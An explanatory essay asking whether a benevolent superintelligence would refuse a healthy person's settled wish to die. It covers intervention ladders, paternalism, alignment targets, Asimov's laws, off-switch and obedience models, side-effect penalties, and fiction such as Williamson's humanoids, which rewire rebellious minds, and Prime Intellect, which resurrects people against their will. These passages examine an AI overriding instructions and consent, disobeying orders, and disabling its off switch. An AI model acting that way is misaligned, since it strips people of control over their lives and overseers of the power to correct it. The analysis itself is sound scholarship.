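# Would a Benevolent Superintelligence Let People Die?

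## What would it mean for a benevolent AI to refuse to let people die?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. None exists yet, though several companies are working towards one. Most writing about the risks concerns an AI that is hostile to people, indifferent to them or broken. A benevolent superintelligence would instead care about human life and wellbeing and work as its designers intended, and it might be able to keep people alive for a very long time. If one of those people asked to die, the AI would have to grant the request or treat it as a mistake to prevent.

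If an AI refused to let people die, they could live for a very long time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that a superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging, so that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. A constant risk of 0.07 percent a year gives an expected lifespan of about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). Bostrom calls this conservative, because a superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and "suicidal depression". Curing depression removes the wish to die that comes with it, which is different from stopping a person who is not ill and still wants to die.

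Suppose that this world exists and that one AI runs both its medicine and its safety systems. Mara, who lives there, is 300 years old and healthy. At Bostrom's rate, about four in five 20-year-olds would reach that age. Every year for ten years, she has asked to die. Her risk of dying in the next decade is only about 0.7 percent, so whether she lives depends almost entirely on what the AI does.

She might intend to act alone, want help, or ask the AI to stop the treatments that hold off aging and let her grow old. To refuse that last request, the AI would have to keep treating her against her will.

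### Why an AI might say no

A participant in a 2025 online discussion noted that people usually do not let others kill themselves, and sometimes place a person in a mental hospital to prevent it. The participant worried that once aging is curable, declining to live forever may count as suicide, and an AI that adopted the same rule might therefore forbid anyone to have a finite lifespan. The participant thought this would be worse than an AI that kills everyone, because people die all the time anyway.

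One reply accepted that this could happen, though it was not the likeliest outcome, and pointed out that a physical AI could not keep anybody alive for literally ever. It also observed that the human rule against suicide comes in three strengths:

- nobody may end their own life
- nobody may do so unless others agree that their situation is bad enough
- nobody may do so unless the wish is clearly fixed and stable.

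The strictest version rules Mara out. The second probably does too, since she is healthy and an outsider would see little wrong with her life. Only the third gives her much of a chance, and her ten years of making the same request would be good evidence under that version.

In the reply, one person guessed that people deliberately choosing an AI's values would be less than 50% likely to permanently lock in the strictest rule. That estimate doesn't cover the possibility that an AI might absorb a rule from human laws and habits without anyone deliberately choosing it. The original argument also has a gap, because people who stop a suicide are usually responding to a crisis, which is very different from forbidding anyone ever to die.

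### The ladder of intervention

"Refusing" can mean anything from saying no to using force. The table sets out the steps as they would apply to Mara.

| Step | What the AI does | What refusal means for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to help | It will not take part in ending her life. | She may still act alone or look for help elsewhere. |
| Dissuading | It argues for going on living and offers treatment or a change of life. | She hears the case against her plan, and the decision stays with her. |
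| Alerting others | It tells her family, a doctor or an authority. | She loses her privacy, and other people may step in. |
| Imposing delay | It makes her wait for a set time. | The answer is "not yet". |
| Physical prevention | It blocks any attempt and keeps her in good health, whether or not she agrees. | She cannot die by choice. |

Public health officials already work with a scale like this. In its 2007 report *Public health: ethical issues*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, introduced an "intervention ladder" that ranks state measures from least to most intrusive. The version in the Council's *Responding to public health threats* (2022) has seven rungs, from bottom to top: doing nothing, monitoring, providing information, giving practical help, setting social defaults, restricting choice and removing choice. Officials choosing a rung should weigh the harm,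 how certain the evidence is, how intrusive the measure is and the views of the people affected.

The Council counts doing nothing as an active choice. This applies with some force to an AI that runs all the medicine. An AI that does nothing keeps Mara alive if her treatment continues by default, but lets her age if the treatment needs renewing. Neither default is neutral, and somebody has to decide which one the system will have.

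*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015), an article in the journal *Public Health*, criticizes the Nuffield ladder for treating every intervention as a loss of personal autonomy. It proposes a ladder with two sides, one for interventions that reduce autonomy and one for those that make people better able to run their own lives. An AI that found and cured a depression Mara did not know she had would be a fair example of the second kind. It is harder to see how decades of physical prevention could qualify.

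The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in distress in the United States can call or text, also escalates its interventions in steps. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If someone is at imminent risk, the counselor first works with them to find the least invasive way to keep them safe. Counselors send emergency services without the person's agreement only as a last resort, when the person remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety or an attempt is already under way. A supervisor must then review the decision, ideally within 72 hours. The policy's *Supplemental Guide* (2024) tells counselors to document their efforts to win the person's cooperation before sending emergency services without it.

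According to 988 Lifeline, fewer than 2 percent of calls involve emergency services, and the caller consents to more than half of those dispatches. Fewer than 1 percent of calls therefore involve a dispatch without the caller's consent.

An AI that copied this practice would mostly talk to Mara. It would still step in if she were about to act, because the policy is to intervene when danger is imminent, even if the person has wanted to die for years. But the policy is for emergencies. It doesn't provide for keeping a person alive for centuries, which no crisis line could do anyway.

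### Declining to help and preventing a death

Philosophers distinguish the bottom of the ladder from the top by separating two rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide describes a right of noninterference, under which others must not stop a person from ending their life. A claim right is stronger, since it can also oblige others to assist. Someone who accepts only the first right can believe that it is permissible to refuse to help Mara but wrong for anyone to restrain her.

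Among humans, declining to help someone die is easy to separate from preventing them from dying. A doctor who declines leaves the patient free to ask another doctor, but in Mara's world there may be no one else to ask. If the AI controls everything that could end a life, and has made the surroundings so safe that accidents hardly happen, then its refusal to help has much the same result as preventing death. An AI meant only to decline to help would have to leave people some way to die that didn't depend on it.

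The steps in between can also shift. According to the same entry, pleading with someone or recommending counseling needs little justification, because these engage the person's reason and leave their conduct free. Restraint, medication, institutionalization and deception do need justification. A superintelligence would presumably be far better at persuasion than any friend or counselor. If it misled Mara about her prospects to change her mind, that would be deception rather than honest dissuasion, even though it never touched her. Companies' rules for today's chatbots deal mainly with the lower steps, since a chatbot has little power to do more.

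### Soft and hard paternalism

How far up the ladder an AI would go depends on its alignment target, meaning what its makers built it to pursue or respect. The target might be people's instructions, preferences or wellbeing, or a set of rules. An AI that follows Mara's instructions would treat her request as an order, while one that promotes her wellbeing would treat it as evidence about how her life is going, which other evidence may outweigh. Researchers have used formal models of obedience to try to specify exactly when an AI should defer. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when an AI may resist what a person says they want for the sake of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good.

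An AI that overrides someone threatens their autonomy, the capacity to run one's life by one's own reasons. On one Kantian view, a choice to die is autonomous if the person makes it for reasons they recognize as relevant to their situation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will benefit them. By this test, honestly trying to dissuade Mara is not paternalistic, and neither is declining to help her if she has other options. Forcing her to wait is paternalistic unless she agreed to the delay beforehand.

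The standard illustration comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone who saw this could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if there is a danger of harm and no certainty of it, Mill thought others should warn the man and then leave the decision to him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

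Soft paternalism, which builds on this case, allows interference only when a choice may be uninformed, impulsive or not truly voluntary. A soft paternalist would hold the man long enough to learn whether he knows the bridge is dangerous, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a view of this kind. He argued that others may supply information and point out faulty reasoning but must respect a voluntary choice. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop the man even when he understands the danger and has made up his mind.

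When Mara first asked to die, a soft paternalist AI had good grounds for delay. It could check whether she was depressed, whether anyone was pressuring her, and whether she understood what else she might do with her life. By the tenth request, it should have finished these checks. If it found nothing wrong and still prevents her death for her own good, it has become a hard paternalist.

An AI could avoid admitting this by counting the wish to die as proof that the person's judgment is impaired. Then no one who asks to die could pass the check. Some philosophers see similar circular reasoning in psychiatry. According to the entry on suicide, they argue that when clinicians treat suicidal behavior as in itself a symptom of disorder, the link between the two becomes a judgment about which choices are reasonable rather than a finding that evidence could test.

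### Two kinds of mistake

In a case like Mara's, the AI can make two mistakes. It can let someone die when their request does not reflect their real interest or settled will (mistaken compliance), or keep them alive when it does (mistaken refusal).

People generally think it is worse to let someone die by mistake than to stop them by mistake, and with good reason. Suicidal impulses often pass, many people who feel them are ambivalent, and an onlooker usually cannot tell how carefully someone has thought about the decision. Death is also irreversible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some ethicists conclude it is better to "err on the side of life". A brief intervention may wrong a person who had reasoned carefully, but it leaves them able to decide later, while a confused person who is allowed to die has no chance to reconsider.

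This argument relies on the intervention being brief. A superintelligence could make it last for the person's whole life, and then the person who had reasoned carefully would never get to decide. Longer lives do not by themselves favor either choice, because they make both mistakes worse. Bostrom puts average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years. With a constant risk of death, Mara at 300 can still expect another 1,400, which is 35 times as much. She loses that much life if the AI wrongly lets her die, and gets that much unwanted life if it wrongly refuses for good.

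In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, writes that medicine tends to work from a "Paternalistic Presumption", which puts the burden of proof on those who would not intervene. He disputes this presumption but doesn't reject paternalism in principle. He argues that a paternalistic intervention is justified only if we can be confident that the person would otherwise be likely to die by suicide, that the intervention works (and works better than one the person would accept), and that it improves their life as a whole. Many interventions fail at least one of these tests, because warning signs produce many false alarms and forced hospitalization can do lasting harm.

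These objections concern what human helpers can know and do, so a superintelligence might escape some of them. It could perhaps predict Mara's actions very well and could certainly make prevention effective. But it would still have to show that the extra centuries were good for her, which she denies. Cholbi also reports that measures tend to work better when people consent to them. The AI could therefore start by asking Mara which checks and how long a wait she would accept.

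## Which AI designs would override a request to die?

An AI would ask Mara which checks she accepts only if its alignment target gave her answer some weight. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel sets out six possible targets. The table lists his targets and definitions, and its last column applies them to Mara.

| Target | What the AI does | Would it let Mara die? |
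|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Yes, the first time she asks |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by what she tells it | Yes, once it is clear that she means it |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior shows she prefers | Probably not |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Yes, if the wish would survive |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Probably not |
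| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Depends on the values |

An AI that follows instructions would also let a teenager die if they asked to after a bad week. Gabriel's general worry about such an AI is that it would take instructions too literally, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI that follows intentions would avoid such misunderstandings and could tell an exasperated remark from a real request. But people can form intentions that are irrational or based on false information, so this AI would do little to protect someone in a crisis who means what they say.

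Revealed preferences are inferred from what people do more than from what they say. For 300 years Mara has eaten, accepted treatment and kept out of danger, which looks like a preference for staying alive. If the AI has also made it impossible to die without its help, she can't do anything that would count as evidence against this. Her behavior could equally come from love of life, fear of pain or habit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the problem mathematically. Without further assumptions, different sets of goals can produce the same behavior, and no amount of observation will distinguish them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient target.

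Informed preferences exclude mistakes that come from ignorance or bad reasoning, but they can include a wish to die. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself. Other philosophers, including Kant, think reason rules out some goals as worthless. An AI built on their view could reject Mara's wish as irrational however well informed she was, but there is little agreement about which goals those are.

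Of these designs, an AI that serves people's interests would most clearly refuse a request to die. Gabriel presents it as an advantage that such an AI "would not be imprudent or assist in self-harm". But the widespread accounts of wellbeing he describes include autonomy as well as health, security and relationships, so an AI that forced Mara to live would damage one of her interests to protect the others.

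It is even less clear what an AI designed to follow "human values" would do, because that depends on which values it follows. Gabriel gives two examples of values an AI might follow. Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else would leave Mara free to die, but Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics probably would not.

### A rule against allowing harm

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws in a 1942 short story. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human or "through inaction" allow a human to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

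An AI that applied these laws to Mara could reason as follows:

1. Death is a harm.
2. Helping Mara to die would injure her, so the AI may not help.
3. Standing aside while she acts alone, or letting her treatment lapse, would allow her to come to harm. The AI must therefore stop her and keep treating her.
4. Her instruction to leave her alone is an order that conflicts with the First Law, so the AI must disobey it.

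This takes the AI from the bottom of the ladder of intervention to the top. The First Law has no exception for consent, so it applies no matter how long Mara has wanted to die or how carefully she has thought about it.

Without the inaction clause, the third step fails. The AI would still decline to help, but it would have no duty to stop her. *AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system for directing many real robots with AI models, drops the clause and uses a version of the First Law that only forbids injuring people. It does so because the robots could do too little for a duty to rescue to make sense. That reason would not apply to a superintelligence that ran all of Mara's medicine.

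Designers can now use such laws more or less as Asimov wrote them, by putting the English text into a language model's instructions. In 2009 roboticists could still object that nobody knew how to program rules written in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and measured how often the model's judgments about which instructions were undesirable matched people's. The judgments of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, matched 85.1 percent of the time with the Three Laws and 83.6 percent with no rules. On questions drawn from hospital injury reports, the laws lowered the match slightly, from 89.7 percent to 87.6.

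Most of the test questions concern everyday hazards, such as a wet floor without a warning sign or a lit stove in an empty kitchen. Nobody wants these harms to happen, so we can learn little about Mara's case from the results. For one of the study's longer rule sets, Sermanet and colleagues had an AI generate 128 rules inspired by science fiction. One puts human safety and wellbeing above all other goals, and another requires the robot to respect people's explicit choices. The two rules conflict over Mara's request, and a literal reading favors safety.

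The first step in the argument is the weakest. *TrustAgent* (2024), which also bases an AI agent's rules on Asimov's laws, warns that "harm" is open to many interpretations. If centuries of unwanted life are a harm too, the AI allows harm whatever it does, and the First Law no longer gives an answer. Expressing the law mathematically doesn't avoid this problem. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) models a First Law robot as an agent whose only preference is to keep someone else from harm, and treats harm as the reverse of wellbeing. The outcome of Mara's case would then depend on how someone chose to score a death on that scale.

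Researchers still use the full version. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes prompts that tell language models to follow four laws, including the inaction clause. The fourth is Asimov's later "Zeroth Law", which forbids harm to humanity and takes priority over the others. That law is unlikely to help Mara, because keeping one person alive does not obviously harm humanity.

### Adding up wellbeing or years of life

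An AI could also refuse because it is trying to produce as much of something good as possible. Gabriel thinks this kind of goal is a natural fit for reinforcement learning, a common training method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Utilitarianism has the same structure, since it aims for as much happiness as possible. Rights are harder to build in, because a right forbids certain actions even when they would raise the total.

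This argument was tentative in 2020, and newer methods weaken it. In Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a language model criticizes and revises answers against written principles, which can include rights. A designer who wants an AI to respect Mara's choice can therefore use written principles as well as a reward to maximize.

The simplest total to maximize is years of life. The AI can expect to add about 1,400 years to that total by keeping Mara alive, and none if she dies now. Her wishes don't count toward the total, so the AI always refuses her request to die. It would also choose 1,401 years in a coma over 1,400 good ones, which suggests that nobody should use this target on its own.

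Wellbeing is a more sensible total, and it doesn't always lead to refusal. Suppose a year of Mara's life would be worth 3 points if she wanted to live it, where 0 is no better or worse than being dead, and keeping her alive against her will lowers that by 2 points. Each year is then worth 1 point, so the AI keeps her alive. If the reduction is 4 points, each year is worth minus 1, and the AI lets her die. The length of her life changes the size of the total but not whether it is above or below zero.

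But the AI could instead raise the total by improving Mara's circumstances, or by changing Mara herself so that she no longer wanted to die. Unless her consent matters in itself, altering her mind might look like the best option. The AI would also count other people's grief against her request. By the same reasoning, if it expected the rest of someone's life to be bad on balance, it would have a reason to let them die even if they wanted to live.

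One alternative is an AI that aims for enough instead of as much as possible. Gabriel calls this "satisficing" and notes that it might also make powerful AI safer. An AI that counted 300 healthy years as enough would have no reason to force more on Mara. Another alternative is to give her a right to refuse treatment that no total can outweigh, though Gabriel warns that it may be hard to guarantee that an optimizing agent respects rights.

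### Second-guessing a fallible person

An AI that only wants to satisfy Mara's preferences can still refuse her request if it thinks the request is a poor guide to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this happens. In the paper's model, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or show the human the plan and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

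The model is about turning off machines, but it fits Mara's case if the robot's plan is to keep her alive. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that living on is worth 10 points to her and a 20 percent chance that it is worth minus 10. Death is worth 0. The expected values are then:

- keeping her alive whatever she says: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6
- letting her die without asking her: 0
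- letting her decide, if she always chooses what is best for her: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Letting her decide gives a better result because she stops the plan only when it is bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that, in their game, a robot never gains by overriding a perfectly rational human, and loses by doing so if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad for her.

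The model also allows for human error. It assumes "noisy rationality", meaning that people usually choose what is better for them but sometimes make mistakes, and do so less often when more is at stake. The chance that Mara lets the plan go ahead is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is what the plan is worth to her and β measures how error-prone she is. If β is close to 0, she is almost never wrong, and if it is very large, her choice is nearly random.

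With β at 5, Mara chooses wrongly about 12 percent of the time, so letting her decide is worth 6.8 points, compared with 6 for ignoring her. With β at 10, she is wrong 27 percent of the time, the value of letting her decide falls to 5.3, and the AI keeps her alive against her will. The break-even error rate in this example is 20 percent, which is also how often the AI would be wrong if it ignored her. The AI therefore defers to Mara only if she is more reliable than it is. If it were 99 percent sure that life was good for her, it would defer only if she made fewer than 1 mistake in 100.

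An AI that is certain what Mara wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. A superintelligence might see an adult much as we see a toddler.

One reply on Mara's behalf is that she may know things the AI doesn't, including what her life is like from the inside. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the human and the AI have different information, a rational AI defers to a human who knows more than it does but need not defer to one who knows less. Mara's claim to be heard would then depend on whether the AI could learn everything relevant about her without asking. The original game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Its designers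 acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. The AI could therefore keep Mara alive while it studied her.

More recent work confirms that uncertainty matters but is not enough to make an AI defer. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first tells the AI which of several options she prefers. The AI estimates her preferences from these comparisons and then chooses whether to defer. If she makes mistakes and the AI has no uncertainty, deferring is never the best choice. If the AI is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on how uncertain it is and how error-prone she is. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, AIs that kept track of their uncertainty about the human's preferences sometimes deferred, while those that kept only a single best guess never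 did.

These results depend on the model of human error, and noisy rationality is a strange model of a request to die. It makes worse mistakes rarer, so someone with β at 10 whose life was worth 100 points would wrongly ask to die only about once in 22,000 times. Under this model, the more Mara had to lose, the more the AI should trust her. But people in a suicidal crisis can be badly wrong even though their life is at stake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related criticism that, to fit the model exactly, a person would have to estimate perfectly how good each option was and make mistakes only when choosing between them. A depressed person may misjudge how good the options are.

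#### When the AI has the wrong idea of what people want

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the more general question of how much better a robot can serve its owner by sometimes disobeying. In their model, a human gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to work out what she wants. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it can do better by acting on its own estimate of what she wants. As it learns more, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

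That proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out things the human cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant considerations were more obedient and still did better than a robot that simply obeyed.

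The first kind of error could be very serious for Mara. The AI might judge lives by health, pleasure, friendship and safety, and assume that more of each is always better. Mara values these too, but she also wants her life to have an end that she chooses. Death scores worst on everything the AI measures, so no way of weighing the four could make her request correct. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on its estimate of someone's preferences will never follow an order that no preferences in its model could justify. Such an AI would refuse every request Mara made over ten years and treat each one as a mistake.

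They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers err on the side of obedience for now. One suggestion is a trial period in which the robot obeys its first several orders (ten, in the simulation) while checking whether its model would have accepted them. If the model would often have rejected them, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

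This advice is hard to apply to a request to die. The model treats each order as separate, so a bad result in one round doesn't prevent the next. If the AI obeys Mara's request, there is no next round. The AI could still test its model of her on her other decisions. If it often failed to understand why she moved house or ended a friendship, it would have little reason to trust its judgment about whether she should live.

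A different approach keeps the power to stop an AI separate from the AI's view of what is good for people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an AI helping a human with uncertain preferences. It requires that the AI neither block nor cause a shutdown, and that preferences about shutdown stay independent of all other preferences. A similar rule for Mara's treatment would let her end it without first convincing the AI that this was in her interests, and would forbid the AI from pushing her to end it.

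### Avoiding irreversible changes

An AI might keep Mara alive without having any view about what is good for her, because its designers told it to avoid side effects. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase in its way. Nobody can list in advance everything the robot shouldn't damage, so some researchers subtract a general penalty from its reward when the world ends up too different from some baseline.

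*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can go wrong. Its measure of difference, relative reachability, is the average reduction, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent can reach other possible states of the world. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. Mara's death would put every state in which she is alive out of reach, so the penalty could be very large.

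The result depends on the baseline. In one test, a simulated agent has to reach a goal in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating is irreversible and the penalty applied no matter who caused the change. An AI with this baseline would have the same reason to stop Mara from dying, even if she acted alone.

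Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then, with some versions of the penalty, put it back to be smashed. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so putting it back returned the world to the baseline. Such a penalty could in principle give an AI that had cured Mara of a fatal disease a reason to undo the cure.

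Krakovna and colleagues got the best results from a "stepwise" baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened without it. Relative reachability combined with this baseline avoided both problems. In Mara's case, the AI would incur no penalty for standing by while she ended her life, but would incur one for an action that killed her. It would tend neither to help her die nor to stop her, much like a robot whose First Law has no inaction clause. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, as when an agent told to make an omelette breaks eggs, so an AI that gave Mara's request enough weight could still help her.

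Even this version needs a definition of doing nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues recognize that this is a problem. If a robot driving on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, and spilled coffee doesn't matter compared with a crash. For an AI that runs a whole society's medicine, the penalty depends on the default its designers chose for treatment. If treatment stops by default, the AI incurs no penalty for letting Mara or anyone else age. If treatment continues by default, stopping Mara's at her request counts as an irreversible effect of the AI's own action.

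These were small grid-based simulations, and designers who know about the sushi problem can avoid it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this line of work by replacing the fixed penalty size with one that adjusts as the AI operates, and it gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Somebody would still have to decide whether Mara's death by her own choice counts as a violation.

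### How sure would the AI have to be?

A simple decision rule makes these designs easier to compare. Let p be the chance that Mara's request is sound, meaning it reflects her real interest or settled will. Let D be the loss if the AI lets her die by mistake, and R the loss if it keeps her alive by mistake.

If the AI complies, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × D. If it refuses, the expected loss is p × R. Complying is better when (1 − p) × D is smaller than p × R, which rearranges to:

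p > D / (D + R)

If a mistaken death is 100 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the AI should comply only if it is more than 99 percent (100/101) sure that the request is sound. The threshold falls to 91 percent if a mistaken death is 10 times as bad, and to 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Some designs refuse Mara because of how they set these numbers. An AI that follows a strict First Law sets R at zero if it reads the law to mean that death is always a harm and unwanted life never is. An AI that counts only years of life also sets R at zero. In both cases the threshold is 100 percent, and no request can pass it. An AI whose model leaves out the thing Mara cares about sets p at zero, so it refuses however low the threshold is. A penalty for irreversible effects increases D. An AI that follows instructions doesn't use the rule and acts as if p were 1.

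The off-switch example also fits the rule. The two mistakes were equally bad, at 10 points each, so the threshold was 50 percent. Before Mara spoke, the AI put the chance that she would be better off dead at 20 percent. If she errs 12 percent of the time, her request raises this chance to 65 percent and the AI complies. If she errs 27 percent of the time, her request raises it to only 40 percent and the AI refuses. How much further this chance should rise after ten years of requests depends on how often a wish to die passes.

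An AI can't learn the ratio of D to R just by watching which options people choose. As Benavoli and colleagues note, such comparisons reveal the order of someone's preferences but not how much more they want one thing than another. The designers would have to supply the ratio or find another way to estimate it. Choosing 100 to 1 means treating one mistaken death as equal to keeping 100 people alive against their settled will. Some people would accept that for a week's wait, but far fewer would for a thousand years. Anyone who thinks the decision belongs to Mara would reject the calculation, because it lets the AI overrule her based on the result.

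A very long life does not by itself raise the threshold. If d is the harm from each year Mara wrongly loses, r is the harm from each year she wrongly has to live, and T is the number of years she has left, then D is d × T and R is r × T. The T cancels out, leaving a threshold of d/(d + r). Counting all of Mara's 1,400 remaining years on one side and only today's average of 40 on the other would be an error. With d equal to r, it would raise the threshold from 50 percent to 97 percent.

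The cancellation assumes that the AI decides only once. If it can reconsider next year, refusing now risks only one unwanted year, while complying still risks losing all 1,400, so the threshold for complying rises above 99.9 percent. That is a reason to wait before an irreversible step. But an AI that repeated the calculation every year, and never counted the years Mara had already waited, could keep refusing her for the rest of her life without ever having decided to refuse permanently.

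## How has fiction imagined kind machines that forbid death?

Novelists described machines like these long before anyone could build them. A story can follow a machine's goal over centuries and show how people live with the result, which formal models of obedience don't do.

### Guarding people from harm

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), small black robots called humanoids open a shop in a quiet town and offer free trials. Each wears a name plate with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Underhill, who sells older and clumsier robots, asks to see a human salesman and learns there isn't one. A humanoid tells him its kind has eliminated unhappiness on many other planets, and that he should think about closing his business.

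The motto doesn't settle what happens when obeying someone would expose them to harm, but in the story the humanoids put protection first. William H. Stoddard's *Perfect Servants* (2006) describes how they won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. She can't drive in the country because human drivers sometimes have accidents, or read novels because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Property owners sign over everything they have in return for lifelong service. Underhill refuses and goes bankrupt. When people find this frustrating, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the urge to rebel and the memory of having rebelled.

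A machine that takes away novels would hardly let Mara die, and it probably wouldn't argue with her for ten years either. After one operation she would stop asking, and anyone who checked on her later would find a contented woman who agreed with her guardians. An AI that maximizes wellbeing might also decide to change Mara's mind. In Williamson's story, such a machine also destroys the evidence of its own mistakes.

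The story assumes that the humanoids count every small risk as harm, but not boredom or helplessness. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of an edition that also contains Williamson's later novel, notes that the humanoids end up forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new. The reviewer finds the later novel more hopeful. Stoddard is less sure and thinks its apparent approval of the humanoids could be grim irony.

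### Ranking death as the worst harm

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published in 2002, works out the consequences of Asimov's laws in more detail. A programmer named Lawrence builds an AI, Prime Intellect, that cannot break the Three Laws. The First Law first overrides his authority on a minor matter, when a gunman fires a shot in a television studio and the AI refuses to appear on screen with Lawrence in public again, even if he orders it to. Lawrence is annoyed but also proud of his creation, and he leaves the rule alone.

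Then Prime Intellect discovers how to move and reshape matter at will. Lawrence hurriedly tries to add some limits. His system grades violations of the First Law, and directly causing a death is the gravest, at severity one. He tries to make three more things violations of severity two:

- altering a person's body without permission
- reading a person's mind to understand or predict what they will do
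- using technology to change a person's surroundings without permission.

Prime Intellect accepts the first two and rejects the third, which conflicts with something the First Law already requires. In a nearby hospital, it is saving Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old woman with advanced cancer whose heart has stopped after a medication error. It restarts her heart, clears the drug from her body and removes her tumors. The drug was also her painkiller, so her pain returns, and the AI doesn't notice.

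Nobody asks Caroline whether she wants any of this. Prime Intellect has accepted a consent rule, but the rule doesn't protect her because the AI considers altering her without permission less serious than letting her die. It then learns from a medical encyclopedia that her underlying condition is old age, which everyone has and will die of unless somebody intervenes.

The AI's goal stays the same throughout this sequence, which begins with the kind of emergency any hospital would treat and ends with a plan to abolish death. Unlike human rescuers, who go home when the crisis passes, an AI that can foresee every death has no natural stopping point.

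Lawrence's two successful rules make Prime Intellect gentler than the humanoids. They forbid it to read or rewire people's minds without permission, so it would leave Mara's wish to die intact but prevent her from dying.

### Arguing with the machine

Nearly 600 years later, Prime Intellect has rebuilt reality as a kind of simulation under its own control and ended death. The characters call this the Change. Most people are glad to be rid of pain and dying, but Caroline, now young and healthy, is furious. She is one of the "Death Jockeys", who seek out lethal experiences, and the AI brings them back every time.

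Prime Intellect divides the harm done by acting by the harm done by not acting, and must act if the ratio is below 1. When somebody dies, the ratio falls to 0, so the AI resurrects them, whatever they wanted. This treats wrongly refusing someone's wish to die as causing no harm.

A Death Jockey can arrange a temporary death through a contract that tells the AI to stay away, even if the person later changes their mind. A plea for rescue is also an order, so the AI then has conflicting orders from the same person. Williams puts the ratio for these contracts at 1.12 originally, high enough for the AI to honor them. Then a woman used a contract with no end date to stimulate the pleasure centers of her brain permanently, and she lost all contact with the world. That one case lowered the ratio to 0.99 and nearly ended a freedom that many people used. Adding a time limit to the contracts raised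 the ratio to 1.06, which is 6 percent above the level the AI requires.

Lawrence can still watch these numbers but can no longer change them. He shows Caroline the ratio for undoing the Change, which stands at 4.6. She starts talking to the AI.

| What happens | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Caroline says that she has not been human since the Change, because being human requires something to work for. | 3.8 |
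| She says that some people might become human again if the AI undid the Change, but not those already lost in pleasure. | 3.2 |
| She says that more people will fall into this state as time passes, and that the AI will have to help them. | 2.8 |
| She says that everybody will do so eventually. | 1.4 |
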